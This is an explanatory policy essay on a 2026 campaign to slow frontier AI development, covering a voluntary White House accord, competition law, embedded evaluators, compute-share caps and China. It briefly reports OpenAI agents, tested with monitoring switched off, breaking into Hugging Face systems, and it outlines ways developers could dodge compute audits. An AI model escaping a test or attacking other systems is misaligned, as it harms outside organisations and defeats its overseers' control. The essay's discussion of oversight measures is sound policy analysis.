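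None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, how much compute it may use or how soon it may release the results. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what Zuckerberg had written two weeks earlier. He and Huang could therefore sign without changing their positions.

The accord is also voluntary, though the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

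Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies already had several of the measures in place. The others could still help. An internal team that checks whether controls are working might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring was off. A board committee that hears directly from safety staff might help when executives brush aside internal warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had done this months before its models began hacking other systems.

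Controls can also slow a company indirectly, since staff have to run them and fix the problems they reveal. But a company that skips them can move faster, and the accord has no penalty for skipping them. The accord's most promising part may be the signatories' pledge to meet regularly to set safety standards, because an agreement about speed would need a forum like that.

### Who would police the leaders?

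Karpf objects to who would be in charge. He thinks each of Amodei's proposals sounds good in the abstract, but that all of them benefit Anthropic, which could revise them when they get in its way. The government would make rivals adopt practices Anthropic already has.

Karpf is particularly critical of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf objects that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who earned a fifth of that for similar work would eventually apply to Anthropic, while matching the salary would require money from funders who have invested in the company. He expects the result to resemble the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the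 accounting firm that approved the energy company's books before it collapsed. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority the evaluator METR has over it.

Amodei wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and a law could also specify who pays them and protect them from dismissal. METR's autumn reviews of Anthropic show that an outsider that depends on a company's goodwill can still publish unwelcome findings, although Anthropic's redactions kept much of the evidence from the public. Karpf is right that voluntary evaluators are a weak check, but that is a reason to give them legal powers, not to keep them out.

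Critics also suspect that the leading developers want to protect their advantage. Amodei comes close to admitting this when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a leader is unlikely to accept an agreement that would make it lose its position, and in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint works because neither side falls behind. The effect on smaller companies is a bigger problem. Monitoring and audits cost a large developer a small part of its budget, but they could keep a new one out of the market.

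In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suspects a different commercial motive, since spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. This would explain why talk of pacing became popular just as companies prepared to sell shares. The explanation fits less well with Anthropic's enormous spending commitments for compute.

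### Open models

The campaign also divided the industry over open-weight models. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Amodei called on July 27 for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and distillation that help China develop powerful open-weight models, but not for a general ban. The next day Zuckerberg argued that giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence" would prevent a few companies and governments from controlling the future.

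Open-weight developers have good reason to worry about pacing. A rule that requires continuing safeguards might exclude their models, since nobody can enforce safeguards on a downloaded copy. Users would then depend on a few American companies and on the government that regulates them. Businesses saw the risk of such dependence in June, when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier, so a limit on the most capable models would not affect them at first. But if the frontier slowed down and they did not, they would soon catch up. Governments would then have to apply the limit to open-weight models too or accept that it no longer worked. None of the campaign's main documents resolves this, though OpenAI said in July that it wanted the open-source community to help design the tools.

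### The cost of waiting

Slowing down also delays whatever good AI would do. Amodei raises this objection to his own position, since he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI would save 10 million lives a year once it is good enough, and that pacing delays this by one year. Ten million people would die who could have been saved. If the danger is that AI kills all 8 billion people alive today, the delay is worth it when it lowers the probability of that by more than 1 in 800. If the worst likely outcome were a severe cyberattack, the reduction would have to be much larger to justify the same delay. And if the extra year doesn't lower the danger at all, the 10 million deaths bring no benefit. People who disagree about pacing often disagree more about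 these probabilities than about the value of medicine.

Axios estimated in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown that disappointed investors could hurt many people who have never used a chatbot. Many American politicians also fear that a slowdown would let China take the lead.

Rao (2026) answers the objection in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* by arguing that caution can make development faster overall, with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". OpenAI's experience over the summer gives this some support, since more care in May might have delayed the company less than the halts that followed the Hugging Face incident. But the argument justifies only caution that saves at least as much time as it takes, and Amodei is asking for more than that.

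### Institutions rather than speed

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put less weight on how fast models improve. They expect AI to transform society, but think its effects will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. They recommend reforming institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. For example, a hospital with good backups can survive a cyberattack whichever model the attacker used.

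Unlike pacing, resilience also works against models that no agreement covers. But it takes time to build, which Altman has used as an argument for pacing. He said on a podcast in July that developers might have to slow down so that society can "harden" against new abilities. The two approaches therefore compete mainly for political attention.

They differ more over dangers that arise inside a developer. Slow adoption does not protect society from an unreleased model that escapes during a test, though better defences at the organisation it attacks would help. Hugging Face, for example, detected and contained the intrusion by OpenAI's agents on its own.

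### Too little for the danger

Other critics think the campaign asks for far too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called the July statement progress but criticized it for "softpedaling". He would have asked for the option to *stop* before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz liked Soares's wording better but thought many fewer people would have signed it.

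In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and used its model to estimate the effect of the measures in Amodei's November essay. Anthropic has adopted two of those measures in a limited form.

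| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting 60–90 days before using a new model for AI research | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians from wide ranges, based on the assumption that developers apply the wait to every improvement. The first column is easy to understand because researchers who must wait two weeks for each new model always work with tools that are two weeks out of date.

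Postponing one large training run does much less. In Lifland's model, a six-week postponement delays dangerous AI by two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models during those six weeks, so they lose little. If he is roughly right, Anthropic's most visible act of restraint, delaying its next model's training, will hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. The delay is still useful if the company spends the time on security.

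Amodei considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks companies can build AI safely and does not want authoritarian states to build it first. Much of the disagreement is about how long the safety research will take. Measures that add several months are a substantial part of the solution if the research takes a year or two, but not if it takes ten. Even Lifland, however, sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice for something stricter.

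### Had anyone slowed down by December?

Release dates show no slowdown. Google released its four Gemini 4 models in roughly the seven weeks after Pichai signed the accord. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after an interval well within its usual range. Anthropic, which had argued hardest for pacing, sped up its releases slightly. It published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, which was 69 days after it launched the previous version. The interval before that had been 84 days.

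Releases would reflect a slowdown only after a delay, because the models released in November were probably well into development when Amodei wrote his essay. But the available evidence about research also suggests that development had not slowed. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

The companies made some changes. Anthropic announced its training delay and its 14-day wait on November 30, too late to affect anything by December. OpenAI's main halts had ended before Amodei's essay came out. On the day of the accord, Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may relieve some pressure from shareholders, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

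A developer could also be moving more slowly than it would have without the campaign, which is all that Altman promised. Extra monitoring, for example, uses compute and staff that could have been used to make models more capable. Outsiders cannot see how fast the company would otherwise have moved, and Amodei predicted that paced progress would still seem fast. On the public evidence, no frontier developer had measurably slowed down by early December 2026, and only Anthropic had announced a specific delay that had not yet ended.

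## Competition law, verification and China as obstacles to a joint slowdown

Frontier developers that favour pacing have not agreed on a pace because competition law may forbid such an agreement, no developer could check whether the others were keeping to it, and Chinese developers would not be part of it. American companies and lawmakers could do a lot about the first two problems without involving China.

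### Why a joint delay may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own does not break it, so Anthropic may wait 14 days before using a new model for research. But if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on the same wait, they would be jointly holding back improvements that customers might otherwise get sooner.

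American courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. A bare promise to release models later looks like a restriction on output, so it is harder to defend than a shared safety test that takes time to pass.

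The Supreme Court has made it difficult for companies to defend an agreement not to compete by saying that it would prevent a catastrophe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had stopped its members from competing on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would be making much the same argument if they told a court that they had to slow down together because racing was dangerous.

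Agreements to slow down a technology have caused legal trouble before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty mentions agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Unlike those agreements, which made products worse for the public, a pacing agreement between AI developers would be meant to make products safer. But the car makers' cases show that companies can break the law by slowing development together even if they never discuss prices.

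European law allows a restrictive agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. This exception gives developers somewhat more room to defend a joint slowdown on safety grounds, but they would still have to explain what their customers gain when the main benefit is a lower risk for everybody.

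Both systems already allow much safety work. Rivals can generally warn one another about security flaws, publish safety research and develop common tests. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Companies face more legal risk when they exchange launch dates or other plans, or when they write a standard that excludes a smaller rival. The common scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google is the safer kind of cooperation because it doesn't set release dates.

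### The lawsuit and the official responses

Customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google within days of Amodei's September essay. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported on September 21 that the suit accused the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California who allege that the companies broke the law by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

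The case looks weak on the public evidence. Several executives praised the same idea, but they named no speed, date or limit, and companies can act alike without having agreed to anything. The companies also kept releasing new models at the usual rate, so subscribers would struggle to show what they had lost. A precise agreement that slowed releases would give future plaintiffs a much stronger case, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their damages.

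Specialists in American competition law had already warned that a collective slowdown could be an illegal agreement (Loupia, 2026, *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*). OpenAI asked Congress to clarify the law (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*).

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded three days after Amodei's essay, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption from competition law (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In his view, the regulations would keep newcomers out and the exemption would let established companies stop competing. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

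Other officials have been cautious or hostile. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's top competition enforcer argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, while a senior American official wanted to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them. Companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called this request "moat-digging", an attempt to protect a leading position.

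Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, particularly of a broad exemption. It has less force against a narrow one that covers named safety measures but not prices, customers or hiring. In November Amodei proposed rules that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Start-ups far behind would not have to follow them, but a company about to catch up would have to, and would have the best reason to complain.

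Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" but also suggest how to structure safety talks in the meantime. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is probably right about tests and warnings, but much less clear for an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

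### A statute, an official letter or an order

Congress could create an antitrust exemption, and some senators have tried. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), they had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. American law also offers other routes.

| Route | What companies would gain | What would remain difficult |
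| --- | --- | --- |
| A statute exempting certain safety measures | Protection from both government and private lawsuits in the US | European law would still apply |
| A business review letter from the Justice Department | A statement of whether the department currently intends to sue | Customers could still sue |
| A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence in court for actions within the approved agreement | The government would have to sponsor it for national defence |
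| A law or order that sets the pace | Companies would not need to agree among themselves | The government would have to choose the pace and enforce it |

The quickest way for companies to find out where the government stands on a specific plan would be to ask for a business review letter. Such a letter would not have stopped the September lawsuit, though, because customers brought it.

A law limiting the pace of AI development would avoid most of the competition-law problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, each would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Competition law is therefore mainly an obstacle to private agreements, so companies that sincerely want to slow down have a good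 reason to ask for legislation.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Any agreement also needs someone to check that developers comply with it. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, describes a plan to give embedded evaluators at Anthropic a desk, an access badge and a laptop. Unlike an ordinary outside tester, an evaluator with that access could read internal documents, examine training and unreleased models, and question the staff responsible.

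Such a person might have prevented some of the trouble at OpenAI. Its monitoring software was switched off for the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, which is hard to discover from a finished model. An evaluator could easily have found out from the right engineer, but would have had to ask. A few outsiders cannot follow everything in a company that runs thousands of experiments, and they depend on its records being complete.

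Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House accord recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry. Until a law requires embedded evaluators, Anthropic can end its arrangement.

### METR's redacted assessment

METR's November assessment of Anthropic used internal company data on how quickly Anthropic's AI research was advancing. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. METR could not have reached this estimate from release dates alone.

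Anthropic redacted the most informative evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers, which is plausible. Details of which research methods work best with AI would be useful to OpenAI or Google, and publishing them could speed up the race that the assessment was supposed to inform. The redactions also protected Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic removed for each reason.

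A company that wants to convince its rivals that it has slowed down may have to show them how it works, and the more convincing the evidence is, the more it helps them. Better relations between the companies would not solve this problem, but the companies could let the same evaluator inspect each of them and publish only whether each was keeping to an agreed limit and how confident it was. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluator's judgement without seeing the evidence, so the evaluator's independence would be very important.

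If a developer publishes that it spent 18% of its compute on making models more capable last month, a rival learns little about how to make a better model, far less than it would from a description of the developer's most successful experiment. Limits that an evaluator can express as a simple number, such as a waiting period or a share of compute, are therefore easier for competitors to accept.

### Amodei's five principles

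Amodei's November essay turns the September plan into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles:

| Principle | What the law would require |
| --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, with disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training |
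| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access to each frontier developer |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait before a developer uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds beyond which a developer may not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security |

The second and fifth principles would go well beyond existing safety policies, because an outsider could stop a company from continuing. They would also remove much of the fear that a careful company will lose to a careless one, since the same rules would bind both. The thresholds will be difficult to write. A regulator can easily count 60 days, but would need a good way to judge whether safety has improved as much as capability.

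Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also writes that companies that follow the new law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes and strongly supports. His proposal is therefore less convenient for the industry than a single federal rule that replaced state laws and protected companies from lawsuits.

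Anthropic has started following parts of the outline itself. Besides the training delay of at least six weeks and the 14-day wait, it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, after dozens already moved. Amodei describes these steps as experiments. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though they had recently fallen below their offer price.

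### How the speed limit would work

The speed limit is meant for when AI does most of the research. Without a limit, a company can immediately use each new model to develop its successor, and the time between generations may shrink until people can no longer check one model before it has helped to build the next. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Safety and security teams could use the model in the meantime, as they can during Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait.

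A 14-day wait would set research back by less than 14 days, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did, 14 days of work with the old model would take 9.3 days with the new one, so researchers would lose 4.7 days. With a 75-day wait, they would lose 25 days.

| Wait | Days lost per generation if each model is 1.5 times as fast | Days lost per generation if each is twice as fast | Total over six generations |
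| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 4.7 | 7 | 28 to 42 |
| 75 days | 25 | 37.5 | 150 to 225 |

The wait delays more progress when each model is a bigger improvement on the last, so it slows research most when research is speeding up most. This is useful in a safety measure, and it doesn't require forecasting when the dangerous period will begin.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician and critic of the AI race, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait almost worthless. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of full self-improvement and extremely dangerous systems. Even if research stopped completely during each wait, that would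 add only 84 days. The calculation above suggests an even shorter delay. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be a more serious limit, but the total delay would still be measured in months rather than years.

Companies could also weaken the rule by training many slightly better models, none of them "significantly more capable" than the last, or by continuing to train one model so that the clock never clearly starts. Because much safety work also improves the product, an evaluator would have to decide which experiments count as safety work, preferably before the company runs them.

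### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a limit that covers research more directly. Each developer would regularly disclose how it uses its compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and the developer would move compute from *capabilities research*, which makes models more capable, to other uses. Larsen and Dean work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also produced Lifland's estimates.

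The disclosure starts with a log of every job on the company's chips, recording the type of work, the user, the kind of chip and the hours used, and in some cases the model, the data and a transcript. The company then converts the hours into a common unit, because the newest chips do more computation in an hour than old ones. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. Finally, the company publishes the totals.

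Larsen and Dean give an example of a company before and after such a change:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The columns do not quite add up to 100% because of rounding.)

The company cuts capabilities research by 70% but has nearly three times as much compute for customers and for safety work. This makes the plan unusually attractive as a form of restraint. A developer that is short of compute, as Anthropic has been, could sell more while it slows down. Safety teams would also gain, whereas a limit on total compute could leave them with less, a risk identified using the mathematical models.

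Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion* by a year. They use the term for a period of extremely rapid progress driven by AI improving itself. They do not think a year would be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

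Such an estimate depends heavily on how much losing compute slows research. Going from 64% to 15% leaves less than a quarter of the original compute. If progress were proportional to compute, a year's progress would then take more than four years. If progress followed the square root of compute, it would take about two years, a delay of about one year. If researchers could replace most experiments with careful thinking by AI, the delay might be only a few months. Nobody has measured how much losing compute slows research at a company where AI largely runs the research.

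The effect of a cap on the *share* of compute used for research also depends on how quickly the company adds chips, because research compute can grow along with the total. At a 15% share, a company would regain its original amount of research compute once its total had grown 4.3-fold, which would take about 25 months if the total doubled every year. A fixed limit in chip-hours would restrict research for longer, but companies would probably resist it more because they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new capacity.

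### Ways to cheat

The simplest way to cheat is to follow the cap on some chips and hide the others. An auditor can make this difficult by comparing the company's log of chip use with its purchases, leases and electricity use. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its log accounts for only 95% of them, the missing hours are equivalent to 5,000 chips running or sitting idle all month without any record. Secretly rented chips are harder to find, though the supplier would also have records.

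Mislabelling is probably a bigger problem. A team could describe a capabilities experiment as safety research, or a friendly company could buy computing time as a "customer" and run the research on the developer's behalf. The developer could also train on its customers' conversations, which is why the proposal would have it disclose how much of its work for customers feeds back into training. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This rule would close a loophole but discourage some useful safety research.

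An auditor could read a random sample of the logs and transcripts, and embedded evaluators could talk to the people who ran the jobs. These checks would miss some violations, but they only need to make large ones likely to be detected, because a company gains little by cheating with 1% of its compute.

Disclosure is useful even without a cap, because rivals could see whether a developer that claims to be slowing down has reduced its research compute. The companies should still be careful about competition law, since publishing last month's audited totals is much safer than telling one another next year's plans.

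### How far ahead of China?

The most common political objection to a slowdown is that China would keep developing AI at full speed. According to Parekh, Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Judging by released models, the gap can be smaller, as it briefly was when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026.

These figures are the basis of the argument against slowing down. The compute cap is supposed to delay AI development by about a year. If it delayed only the United States, the American lead would be gone. A government that expects AI to decide wars would regard this as reckless, and to it even a small chance of falling behind could outweigh a modest gain in safety.

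Shorter delays would use up much less of such a lead. Anthropic's six weeks would take between about a tenth and a quarter of it if every American developer did the same. Chinese developers would also be set back, because they learn from American models and sometimes train on their answers. Without better American models to copy, they would have to do more of the work themselves. It is uncertain how much this would slow them, so it would be unwise to count on it.

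Amodei responds that the United States can give up some of its lead and has other ways of holding China back. If the danger is that people will lose control of AI, a six-month lead over China helps only if American companies use those months to work on safety. Better security can also protect the lead, since a company that fails to guard its model may lose its whole advantage to whoever steals it. Anthropic's delay is partly meant to improve that security.

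The two sides disagree mainly about which danger comes first. Those who worry most about a hostile government with better AI do not want to lose even a month, while those more worried about losing control see less difference between an American model and a Chinese one if nobody can control either.

### Export controls and the hotline

Compute is the easiest part of China's AI industry for the United States to influence. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although the Trump administration relaxed some limits in 2025. Chinese developers have less compute than their American rivals, and tighter controls could maintain that gap while the Americans slow down.

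Amodei supports three bills for this purpose, which Mowshowitz lists as the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security acts. Senator Jim Banks got AI OVERWATCH into the Senate's annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). As introduced, AI OVERWATCH would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips to China. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location, which might later help inspectors check compliance with an international agreement.

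Export controls also make diplomacy harder. Beijing may doubt that a country trying to limit its access to chips wants a fair agreement on AI, and the controls give Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own chips. If Washington were willing to relax some of the controls, it could still offer to do so in return for limits that it could verify. Amodei wants to keep the controls in place while pursuing cooperation on safety, which would leave the United States with less to offer.

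The Chinese government has supported international work on AI safety in general terms. It signed the declaration at Britain's AI summit in 2023 and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in 2025. Zhipu, the developer now called Z AI, was among the sixteen companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. None of this limits the speed of development, but it suggests that at least some Chinese institutions are willing to discuss the subject.

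In September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in his November essay. The hotline could help in a case like the Hugging Face attack. If agents escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese company, Beijing might think the United States had attacked deliberately, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Officials could use the hotline without revealing how their models work or agreeing to slow down, so it cannot show either government how fast the other's companies are moving.

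### What American companies could do without a treaty

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could solve much of the verification problem themselves. They could admit embedded evaluators, keep complete logs of their compute, hire the same auditor and publish past totals in the same format. An agreement on accounting rules would be much easier to defend under competition law than an agreement on how much research each company does. An auditor with a year's practice would also be ready if Congress later imposed a cap.

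The developers could reduce the legal problem by asking the Justice Department about one specific plan, and by lobbying together for a waiting period that applies to every frontier developer. In the meantime, each could adopt a longer wait on its own, as Anthropic has done with its 14 days. They could not grant themselves immunity from lawsuits, set American export policy or inspect a data centre in China.

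The three leading companies could not make other American companies join a slowdown. Meta opposes coordinated pacing, and xAI is close enough behind the leaders to benefit if they slow down. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which is less than their lead over China. If only the three leaders slowed down, they would probably lose their position to an American rival before a Chinese one. A federal law could prevent that without Beijing's consent.
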